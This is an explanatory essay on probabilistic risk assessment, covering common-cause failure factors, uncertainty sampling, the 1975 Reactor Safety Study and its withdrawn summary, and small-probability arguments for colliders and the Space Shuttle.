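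*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry alpha factor of 0.0138 for failures while running in pairs of emergency diesel generators, meaning that 1.38% of failure events disable both. Each of those events involves two generator failures, so about 2.7% of a given generator's failures are shared. If 2.7% applied to the example plant, the accident frequency would be 0.000037 per year, a third of the frequency calculated with the round figure of 10%.

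Bui and colleagues object that such values come from sparse data, which do not separate the causes of shared failures and are slow to reflect new equipment or better maintenance. A new reactor design may have no data. They simulated 40 years of cracking, inspection and repair in one brass coupling of the generators' oil system, and obtained an alpha factor of about 0.0023 for that mechanism. Because the coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded generator failures, including the simulation lowered the overall value slightly, from 0.0138 to 0.0136. The probability of an imperfect repair contributed most to the uncertainty in the simulated figure. They acknowledge that data for checking the simulation directly are generally unavailable, so the method replaces some judgements about old records with judgements about maintenance and metal fatigue.

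Dependence is especially hard to estimate for earthquakes, which shake everything in a building at once. Many specialists had long believed that the standard method could be improved, but they had not agreed on how when the NRC began research on the problem.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the trees

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst usually combines them by Monte Carlo simulation:

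1. The software draws a random value for each input from its distribution.
2. It calculates the accident frequency from those values.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. It sorts the results. Out of 10,000, the 9,500th from the bottom is the estimated 95th percentile, and the average of them all is the estimated mean.

Latin hypercube sampling usually needs fewer runs than ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. For 100 runs, the software divides each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. For each input, one of the runs therefore always uses a value from the top 1% of the distribution. With 100 ordinary Monte Carlo draws, there is a 37% chance of missing the top 1% of a given input. Drouin and colleagues advise using Latin hypercube sampling for this reason but do not require it. Bohn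 and colleagues mention possible bias as a disadvantage, and neither sampling method can correct an inaccurate input distribution.

### When identical parts share one unknown failure rate

In the example of the two generators without shared causes or floods, suppose their failure probability has the lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.01 and an error factor of 5. In each run, the software should draw one value and use it for both generators, A and B. They are the same model, and the analyst estimated both from the same records, so they share one unknown failure probability.

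| Accident frequency per year | Separate values for A and B | One value for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000004 | 0.00000015 |
| Median | 0.0000038 | 0.0000038 |
| Mean | 0.00001 | 0.000026 |
| 95th percentile | 0.000037 | 0.000096 |

Drawing a separate failure probability for each generator makes the distribution too narrow, because a high value for one is often paired with a low value for the other. It also makes the mean too low. The average of a squared quantity exceeds the square of its average by the variance, so the error grows with uncertainty about the failure probability. When one value is used for both generators, the choice of distribution shape also matters. Replacing the lognormal with the beta distribution then gives a mean of 0.00002.

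Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin and colleagues illustrate it with two parallel valves, using data from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. Drawing separately for each valve understates the mean probability that both fail by a factor of 2.7, and the variance by a factor of about 50. The NRC mostly compares means with its acceptance guidelines, so an error like this could change a decision. Analysts also usually have the software discard combinations of failures below a cutoff frequency to keep the number manageable, so the error can cause an important combination to be dropped.

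The state-of-knowledge correlation arises because the analyst uses the same records for both generators, so it is present even if nothing that happens to A ever affects B. It is easy to confuse with common-cause failure, in which one event breaks both generators, but correcting for one does not correct for the other.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) disagree with the standard practice of treating the failure rates of similar parts as correlated. They argue that analysts have misunderstood which data count as correlated, and that treating the rates as uncorrelated is more realistic and still overestimates how often a group of parts fails. Their argument is strongest where the spread of the distribution reflects real differences between individual machines, because two machines could then have quite different failure rates. It is weaker for two generators of the same make, in the same room, with the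 same maintenance crew. Most distributions reflect both differences between machines and uncertainty about a rate they share, and the analyst has to judge which contributes more.

An older method, the Maximus/Bounding approach, kept data and judgement apart. Bohn and colleagues attribute it to Spencer and Easterling. The analyst calculates confidence limits for the inputs that come from designed tests and sets the others to low, middle and high values. This gives three ranges, one for statistical uncertainty, one for subjective uncertainty and one for both together, so an official could see how much of the overall range came from opinion. For LaSalle, Bohn and colleagues nevertheless recommended Latin hypercube sampling, which combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single distribution.

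### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (Drouin et al., 2017) divides knowledge uncertainty into three types. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the values of the inputs, such as the 0.01. *Model uncertainty* arises when analysts disagree about how best to represent some part of the plant. For instance, they may not know how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave after losing their cooling, or whether equipment keeps working in a room that has lost its ventilation. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns whatever analysts leave out of the assessment, knowingly or not. The boundaries between the types are not sharp. Moving from independent generators to a beta factor of 10% could count as a change of model, or as a change to a parameter that used to be zero. The NRC's web page for the guidance still listed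 the 2017 revision as the latest in August 2026.

Analysts routinely build distributions only for parameter uncertainty. For model uncertainty, they typically choose one model and test how far the result changes under another. They may also adopt what Drouin and colleagues call a consensus model, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. Drouin and colleagues write that this essentially removes the need to address the uncertainty. It settles which model to use in a regulatory application, but the equipment may still behave differently from the model. For known omissions, such as an assessment without earthquakes, analysts either extend the assessment or calculate an upper bound on the risk to show that the omission is unimportant. They can't calculate a bound for scenarios nobody has thought of, so regulators rely on safety margins and similar protections.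 A reported 95th percentile may therefore express 95% confidence only on the condition that the model is right and nothing important is missing.

Analysts can include model uncertainty in the distribution by giving each rival model a weight. In each run, the software chooses a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Drouin and colleagues describe this as unusual but cite exceptions such as the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents and a method for assessing earthquake hazards. Bohn and colleagues add that the weights have to come from expert opinion and depend on the analyst, which has led some people to reject the approach.

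If the analyst gives equal weight to a model with independent generators and one with a beta factor of 10%, the mean accident frequency is 0.000059 per year, the average of 0.00001 and 0.000108. Using the weights as probabilities makes sense only if exactly one of the models is true, so the list must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Real lists rarely meet either condition. If a colleague adds a third model with a beta factor of 12%, and all three receive equal weight, the mean rises to 0.000082. Nobody has learned anything about the generators; the mean rises because adding a near-duplicate cuts the independent model's weight from one half to one third. And if both original models omit the river, no choice of weights can produce a frequency above 0.00011, even though floods alone may cause 0.0002 accidents per year.

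Each weight can also be read more modestly, as confidence that a model is the best one available. This reading doesn't assume that one of the models is true, but it leaves unclear what the percentiles of the combined distribution mean. Analysts can avoid this problem by reporting each model's result separately, but the official then has several numbers and no rule for choosing among them.

The table starts from the original calculation and makes one change at a time. The combined effect of several changes is not the product of their separate effects. For example, using one value for both generators raises the mean by 160% when their failures are otherwise independent, but by only 12% when 10% of failures are shared.

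| Choice | Mean accident frequency per year | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original: independent generators, known failure probability, no floods | 0.00001 | – |
| Count three slow starts as successes | 0.0000049 | Half |
| One uncertain failure probability for both, beta distribution | 0.00002 | 2 times |
| One uncertain failure probability for both, lognormal distribution | 0.000026 | 2.6 times |
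| Shared causes, 2.7% of failures | 0.000037 | 3.7 times |
| Equal weights on independence and a 10% beta factor | 0.000059 | 6 times |
| Shared causes, 10% of failures | 0.00011 | 11 times |
| Include floods, estimated from the river and the barrier | 0.00021 | 21 times |
| Include floods, estimated from the clean record with a Jeffreys prior | 0.001 | 100 times |
| Include floods, estimated from the clean record with a flat prior | 0.002 | 200 times |

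## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the withdrawal of its summary

Reasonable choices changed the calculated accident frequency of the two-generator plant by a factor of about 400. The first engineers to assess whole power reactors had to make thousands of such choices, and they published their results during a national dispute over nuclear power. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number, began in 1972 under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

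A government study in 1957 had estimated an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident but had not tried to estimate the probability of one. Rasmussen's team was to estimate both the damage and the probability. Its instructions included a warning that the results "of necessity will be imprecise in some aspects". As the team grew more confident, it added the more ambitious aim of estimating the risk to the public realistically, instead of relying on the deliberately cautious assumptions that regulators normally make.

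### The core-melt estimate

The team analysed two plants in detail, one with a pressurized water reactor and one with a boiling water reactor. The event trees for the first plant alone contained about 130,000 possible accident sequences. Analysts discarded most of them as physically meaningless or too improbable to matter. They estimated that the core would melt 0.00006 times per year in the pressurized water reactor and 0.00003 times per year in the boiling water reactor. They gave an upper bound of 0.0003 and rounded the average to 0.00005, or one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that average rate, the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 would have one core melt every 200 years on average.

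This estimate was high for its time, fifty times the often-quoted figure of one in a million. Most of the difference came from small leaks and transients, which are events, such as a loss of outside power, that require the reactor to shut down. Large pipe breaks accounted for only about a tenth of the total.

The study compared its estimate of 0.00005 per reactor-year with experience. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without a nuclear accident that affected the public, which suggested a frequency below 0.001 per reactor-year. Only about 200 of those years came from commercial plants like the ones in the study, far too few to test the estimate.

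### One chance in five billion

A core melt would usually harm few people outside the plant, according to the study, because a disaster also requires the containment building to fail badly, the weather to be unfavorable and many people to live downwind. For the worst accidents that begin with a small leak, the calculation was roughly:

- small pipe break: 0.001 per year
- failure of a safety system: 0.01
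- severe failure of the containment: 0.1
- unfavorable weather: 0.1
- dense population downwind: 0.01

The product is one in a billion per reactor-year, which is about the frequency of the largest accident in the study, with 3,300 early deaths. Rasmussen's team pointed out that the last two factors came from weather records and census data. They argued that even a gross error in the failure probability of the safety system could raise the result by a factor of only about 100. This fairly answers people who distrust any figure as small as one in a billion, as long as the factors are independent or the analysts have allowed for the links between them.

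The study's Executive Summary compared the risk of reactor accidents with everyday dangers. It put a person's chance of dying in a given year at 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents. It rated an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one of 100 reactors as about as likely as a meteor that killed 1,000 people in an American city. The NRC's press release repeated the figure of 1 in 5 billion for a person living near a plant. The agency's chairman at the time called the report "a soundly based and impressive work" (Hendrie 1979, a letter to Congress from a later chairman).

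For the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor site, one in five billion works out to one death every 330 years. This counts only people who die soon after an accident because, according to a footnote, comparable long-term figures were not available for other hazards. The summary also estimated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. It put the probability of ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million. The summary's main graphs would therefore show the accident with 170 extra cancers a year as one with fewer than ten deaths.

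### Three control rods

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear policy, asked the NRC for a review of the study. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he complained that supporters had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson law, which limits what companies must pay after a nuclear accident. The Atomic Energy Commission had already told Congress in 1972 that the study would inform its recommendations on that law.

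The NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics of the study, past defenders and people with no previous involvement. The best-known criticism in their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), concerned the study's method for common-cause failures.

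A boiling water reactor stops its chain reaction by inserting control rods into the core. The study needed the probability that three particular neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. The analysts constructed two models:

- The rods fail independently. The probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².
- In 1% of the cases in which one rod fails, all three fail. The probability is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

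These results differ by a factor of a million. The analysts treated them as lower and upper bounds, assumed a lognormal distribution with the two bounds placed symmetrically around its middle, and took the geometric mean:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

People called this the square-root bounding model. Lewis and colleagues wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the two models were equally far from the truth. A normal distribution would have given the ordinary average of the two results, about 500 times higher than the study's answer.

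| Method | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10⁻¹² |
| Shared failures in 1% of cases | 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean (the study's answer) | 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary average | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean of a lognormal with the two models at its 5th and 95th percentiles | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row shows a further problem with using the geometric mean of the bounds, which is the median of the lognormal distribution. The bounds are so far apart that the distribution's mean is almost 7,000 times higher than its median, and higher than the upper bound. An analyst who accepted both models and the lognormal shape could therefore still report a probability thousands of times larger than the study's, by using the mean instead of the median.

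The geometric mean also gives the less believable model as much influence as the other. If the lower bound rises a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰, the geometric mean rises tenfold, while the ordinary average hardly changes. The beta-factor model avoids this problem. With a beta factor of 1%, it gives about 10⁻⁶.

The effect on the study as a whole was smaller than these ratios suggest. Lewis and colleagues explained that the calculation drew so much criticism because it was mathematically clear, whereas arguments over other judgements ended with each side calling the other wrong. They also described a check against experience. A test at a German plant of American design had found the shutdown system inoperable, the only such failure the NRC's staff counted in 659 reactor-years. If monthly tests leave a failure undiscovered for two weeks on average, the probability that the system is unavailable is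 about 0.00006, four to five times the study's estimate.

When data are scarce, the reviewers preferred bounds to a single number, provided that the bounds are narrow enough to be useful and that analysts carry them through the rest of the calculation. This approach is close to the later p-box. The study had instead reused the square-root method for earthquakes, which it found to be an unimportant source of risk. It estimated the chance that two independent safety systems would fail together, although an earthquake is a shared cause of failure.

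Rasmussen's team had considered shared causes elsewhere. It attributed 68% of the failure probability of one emergency cooling system to them. It also argued that in most sequences shared causes could add little, because a single failure was already enough to disable a safety system. The reviewers replied that the team had looked for shared causes mainly in the event trees it had kept. A fire or an earthquake could also make a discarded sequence likely.

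### Error bands that were too narrow

The study stated its probabilities with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in each direction. Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that the uncertainty band was too narrow, but they did not offer a replacement.

These two findings are compatible. Some of the study's choices made reactors look more dangerous. Its analysts often used the cautious values that regulators prefer, and they gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise. Improvisation helped in March 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many supposedly independent safety systems and the staff prevented a worse accident partly by using a pump meant for another purpose. Other choices, such as how the study treated common-cause failures and fires, made reactors look safer. The reviewers could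 not judge which set of errors was larger.

But they could see sources of uncertainty that the band left out. The control-rod calculation hid a millionfold difference between the results of its two models. The team had also extended its results from two reactors to 100 without widening the band for differences between plants. In the boiling water reactor the team studied, an automatic device cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other boiling water reactors lacked this device in 1975.

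The study reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. Widening the error factor from 5 to 20 would have raised the mean from 0.00008 to 0.00026 core melts per reactor-year, while the median stayed at 0.00005.

The study fitted lognormal distributions to almost all its data, sometimes so badly that every data point lay on one side of the curve, but the reviewers thought this unlikely to cause errors of more than a factor of two or three. They were more troubled by analysts who treated events with known causes as random. In the Browns Ferry fire, the last four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The study assumed that their failure time followed an exponential distribution with that average, which gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. The reviewers noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just driven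 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of driving 500 miles on the next one.

### Expert judgement as an input

Lewis and colleagues defended the study's use of subjective probabilities, which some critics had dismissed as only opinions. They considered it necessary and appropriate, since the study could not have produced any failure probabilities otherwise. They cited racetrack betting, where the final odds are the subjective probabilities of handicappers and bettors and agree remarkably well with the results over many races. They added that Rasmussen's team had asked for judgements only about individual steps in an accident, never about the overall probability of a core melt.

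They attached the conditions that analysts must label subjective probabilities and state their limits, and should be especially careful where nobody has any experience. Their example was the rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core. The study put the probability of a rupture at one in 10 million per vessel-year, and calculated that a rupture would have to be about 100 times more likely before it significantly affected the total risk.

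Bettors see thousands of races, so the racetrack is a good comparison for pumps and valves, which fail often enough for engineers to discover when their estimates are wrong. The comparison doesn't support the figure for vessel ruptures, which are so rare that an engineer could be wrong by a factor of 100 and might never find out.

A panel of eminent physicians, geneticists and other specialists advised the study on the health effects of radiation. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the study's team did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion, and that its stated uncertainty was too narrow as a result. The study assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the normal cancer rate. Some specialists thought that it multiplies the normal rate, which would raise the estimates by a factor of 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and 4 if it lasted for life.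 For cancers at low dose rates, Lewis and colleagues thought the upper limit should be about five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten times.

### Completeness and von Hippel's dissent

The reviewers concluded that event trees and fault trees are a sound method because they only apply logic, but that no set of trees can be complete, even in principle. Analysts can at best show that their omissions are small. The reviewers counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the overall risk.

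The group's members disagreed about whether the study met this standard. Nobody had found such an omission in the three years since publication. Some members concluded that unidentified accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, but others still expected someone to find an omission. The group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error were as unimportant as the study claimed.

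Frank von Hippel of Princeton University went further in two footnotes, doubting that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the core-melt probability was far below the limit set by experience. Several hundred reactor-years without a core melt show only that core melts happen less often than about once in several hundred reactor-years. The study's estimate was up to a hundred times lower, and the difference depended entirely on the trees and their inputs.

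The more optimistic members reasonably replied that if the estimate were badly wrong, warning signs of accidents missing from the study should have begun to appear. They knew of none, except possibly Browns Ferry. That is a large exception, because Browns Ferry was the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor up to then, and it began with a fire, which the study did not treat as an important cause.

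### Peer review and the summary

The study team sought criticism of its draft and received about 90 letters, but Lewis and colleagues judged the peer review inadequate. Few outside organizations had the resources to check such a large study, and many of the qualified people worked for the reactor industry. The report was nearly a foot thick, had no index, and made readers follow calculations from one appendix to another. One reviewer told the Lewis group that a company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version.

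The reviewers also found that Rasmussen's team had replied weakly to valid criticism. To defend fault trees, the team printed a graph in which the observed failure rates of about 50 systems lay within a factor of 4 of the predictions. The team did not mention that these were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part, so the graph was poor evidence about combinations of failures in a reactor. In another reply, the team stated that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the legal limit after a certain accident. The reviewers used the study's own figures and found that it would exceed the limit tenfold.

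The reviewers aimed some of their strongest criticism at the Executive Summary, by far the part of the study most read by politicians and the public. They said it described the report poorly, did not show the full consequences of an accident, and did not emphasize the uncertainty enough. The factor of 5 appears only in notes under the graphs, and the text gives the probabilities of one in 20,000 and one in five billion without a range. Several critics of the draft had asked the team to label the deaths on the graphs "early fatalities". The team kept "fatalities", which the reviewers called an egregious case of ignoring good advice.

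The summary said that society, not the study team, should judge whether the risk was acceptable. But its statement that lightning is 2,500 times more dangerous than reactors strongly suggested that the risk was acceptable. The reviewers thought the NRC should have published any such comparison separately instead of attaching it to a technical study as its summary.

### The 1979 policy statement

On January 18, 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC accepted the review's findings. In a policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, the Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". It also no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

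The Commission reconciled these positions in its instructions to the NRC's staff. Staff could use PRA to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, since an error common to both sides often matters less. Without adequate data, they could not use it to estimate a system's absolute failure probability. They also could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to state the wide uncertainty and note how hard it is to have confidence in estimates far below the values set by experience. Von Hippel's objection, which had been a footnote in the review, now applied to the whole staff. The NRC also had to send a copy of the review with every future copy of the study.

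On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said the review showed that nuclear power was less certain to be safe than people had thought, not that it was less safe. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said that the claim of proven safety had been demolished and that no one could any longer rule out that reactors were unsafe. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, replied that reactor safety had always depended on engineering standards and backup systems, not on Rasmussen's numbers. Kendall also said that the Atomic Energy Commission had badly needed a reassuring report and had got one, though he did not accuse Rasmussen's team of dishonesty.

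### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organization, had published its own reviews of the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the EPRI and Lewis reviews generally agreed, except on the failure of a reactor to shut down after a transient and on whether the study's results were too high or too low, which Lewis's group had said it could not determine. The company concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and could not be too low by more than a factor of 4. It agreed with Lewis's group that the error bands were too narrow, and estimated the shortfall at a factor of 13.

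Reducing the core-melt estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year by a factor of 12 would give one in 240,000. If the median falls by that factor while the error factor rises from 5 to 65, the 95th percentile rises only from 5 to 5.4 times the study's original estimate. Nearly all the added uncertainty is therefore toward lower risk.

The industry had an obvious interest in this answer, but that does not make it wrong, and the reviewers themselves had listed several reasons why the study might be too pessimistic. However, they found that nobody could yet say whether the study overstated or understated the risk. Critics of nuclear power shared this view, and the group's report records no dissent from Walter Loewenstein, a reviewer who worked for the industry's research institute, EPRI.

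## Why very small calculated probabilities are hard to trust

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the frequency of its largest accident at about one in a billion per reactor-year. The Lewis group examined the factors behind such figures one at a time, but any probability this small is also hard to trust because the chance that the analysts made a serious mistake is much larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The decision maker needs P(X), which is

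P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, which the report leaves out.

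A figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so allowing for a mistake raises it even if the mistake could just as easily have made it too high. The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities, where the same doubt might turn 10% into 10.001%. The formula therefore adds little to the debate over AI catastrophe because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people claim in that debate are very far from tiny.

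### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN built to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Critics feared that the collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with cosmic rays, which are particles from space. Their collisions at LHC energies or above have already amounted to the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs on Earth and about 10³¹ across the visible universe, yet the Earth and the stars still exist.

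This argument has a gap. Anything that a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while the products of a head-on collision in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues filled the gap with three more arguments:

- Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists accept but that no experiment has directly detected.
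- If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where billions of them would have built up without doing any harm.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to damage the Earth for billions of years, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs.

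The report concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Ord and colleagues praised its thoroughness but did not think it should be the final word. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a probability below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the probability of disaster when the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the probability was that low without a substantial argument, though they stressed that the numbers were only illustrations.

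*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, says that most of the upper bound on the LHC's risk comes from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. This is correct only for the upper bound, because the machine could be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody has measured how often risk assessments contain serious flaws, so Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in science and medicine for comparison. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

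These rates measure different things. Most of the errors in the last sample were rounding and copying mistakes, which seldom reverse a conclusion, while retractions include only problems that somebody noticed. None of the rates comes from work that physicists wrote for critics eager to find a mistake. A figure of 1 in 1,000 for the LHC report is therefore only a reasonable guess.

Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Theories, models and calculations have each failed in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactive heating, which no one yet knew about, so he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution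 of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one piece of software supplied data in imperial units to another that expected metric ones.

Longer arguments have more places where an error can occur. An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an earlier accelerator in New York State, put the risk of a strangelet disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument needed about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole would have a 0.3% chance. Ord and colleagues write that this chance of error would easily overshadow the estimate, but that is true only if the probability of disaster given an error is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

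The safety case for RHIC had a flaw. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* had cited the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays as evidence of safety. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that arguments from the Earth's survival were incomplete, because any observer would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode is good evidence that experts overlook flaws and that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

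### What to assume if the argument fails

The result depends just as much on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. The reported probability is one in a billion throughout the table.

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
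| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* proposes that when an argument fails, you should go back to the probability you would have assigned without it. If an election model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and the model turns out to be worthless, the candidate's chance goes back to about 50%. In a lottery with a billion players, each player's chance stays at one in a billion under the same rule, because a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favor one player than another.

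The rule is sensible, but its result depends on how likely people would think a collider was to destroy the Earth if there were no safety argument. They disagree about that probability, and it has less evidence behind it than any other premise. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, as in the LHC example. If the probability of disaster without the argument is 1 in 100, the second term is 6,500 expected deaths, well over the limit of 1,000. If it is 1 in a million, the second term is less than one expected death.

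Some critics object to the whole procedure. *Advancing Certainty*, a post by the pseudonymous writer komponisto, argues that we need reasons to believe a model may be wrong, as we do for any other belief. On this view, scientists found Kelvin's mistake and no longer make it, so a list of past errors exaggerates the chance of error today. This is a good argument against lowering confidence in every calculation by a fixed amount. It is weaker for colliders, because Tegmark and Bostrom found a kind of mistake that the earlier safety analyses had not allowed for.

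Ord and colleagues also considered whether their argument would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They accepted that their own argument might be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the overall probability in their example would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

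### Do several arguments help?

A second argument helps if it can still hold when the first one fails. If two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the flaws come from a shared mistake, such as a wrong theory behind both arguments, the beta-factor formula puts that chance at about 1 in 900.

The LHC safety case is unusual because part of the dependence between its arguments strengthens it. If the first argument fails, the second is more likely to hold. A black hole would lose its electric charge through a process very similar to Hawking radiation, so if physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, black holes would probably keep their charge, and any produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth.

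The authorship is less independent. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both the safety report and the detailed study of stable black holes that it draws on, and four of the report's five authors worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses the risk.

### The Space Shuttle

Collider risk estimates can't be checked against a record of past disasters, but the Space Shuttle flew often enough for its risk estimates to be compared with its record. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures near 1 in 100. If management's figure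 were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Estimates of the chance that a main engine would fail varied as much. Management again gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

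A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the part that destroyed Challenger. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to slightly below 1 in 100. In a February 1985 document, NASA officials dismissed comparisons with such records, arguing that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This assumes what they needed to show. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying "statistics don't count for anything".

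Officials also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. On a previous flight, hot gas had eroded the boosters' rubber seals to a depth of one-third of their radius, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The two losses all but rule out management's figure, but they are too few to estimate the risk precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

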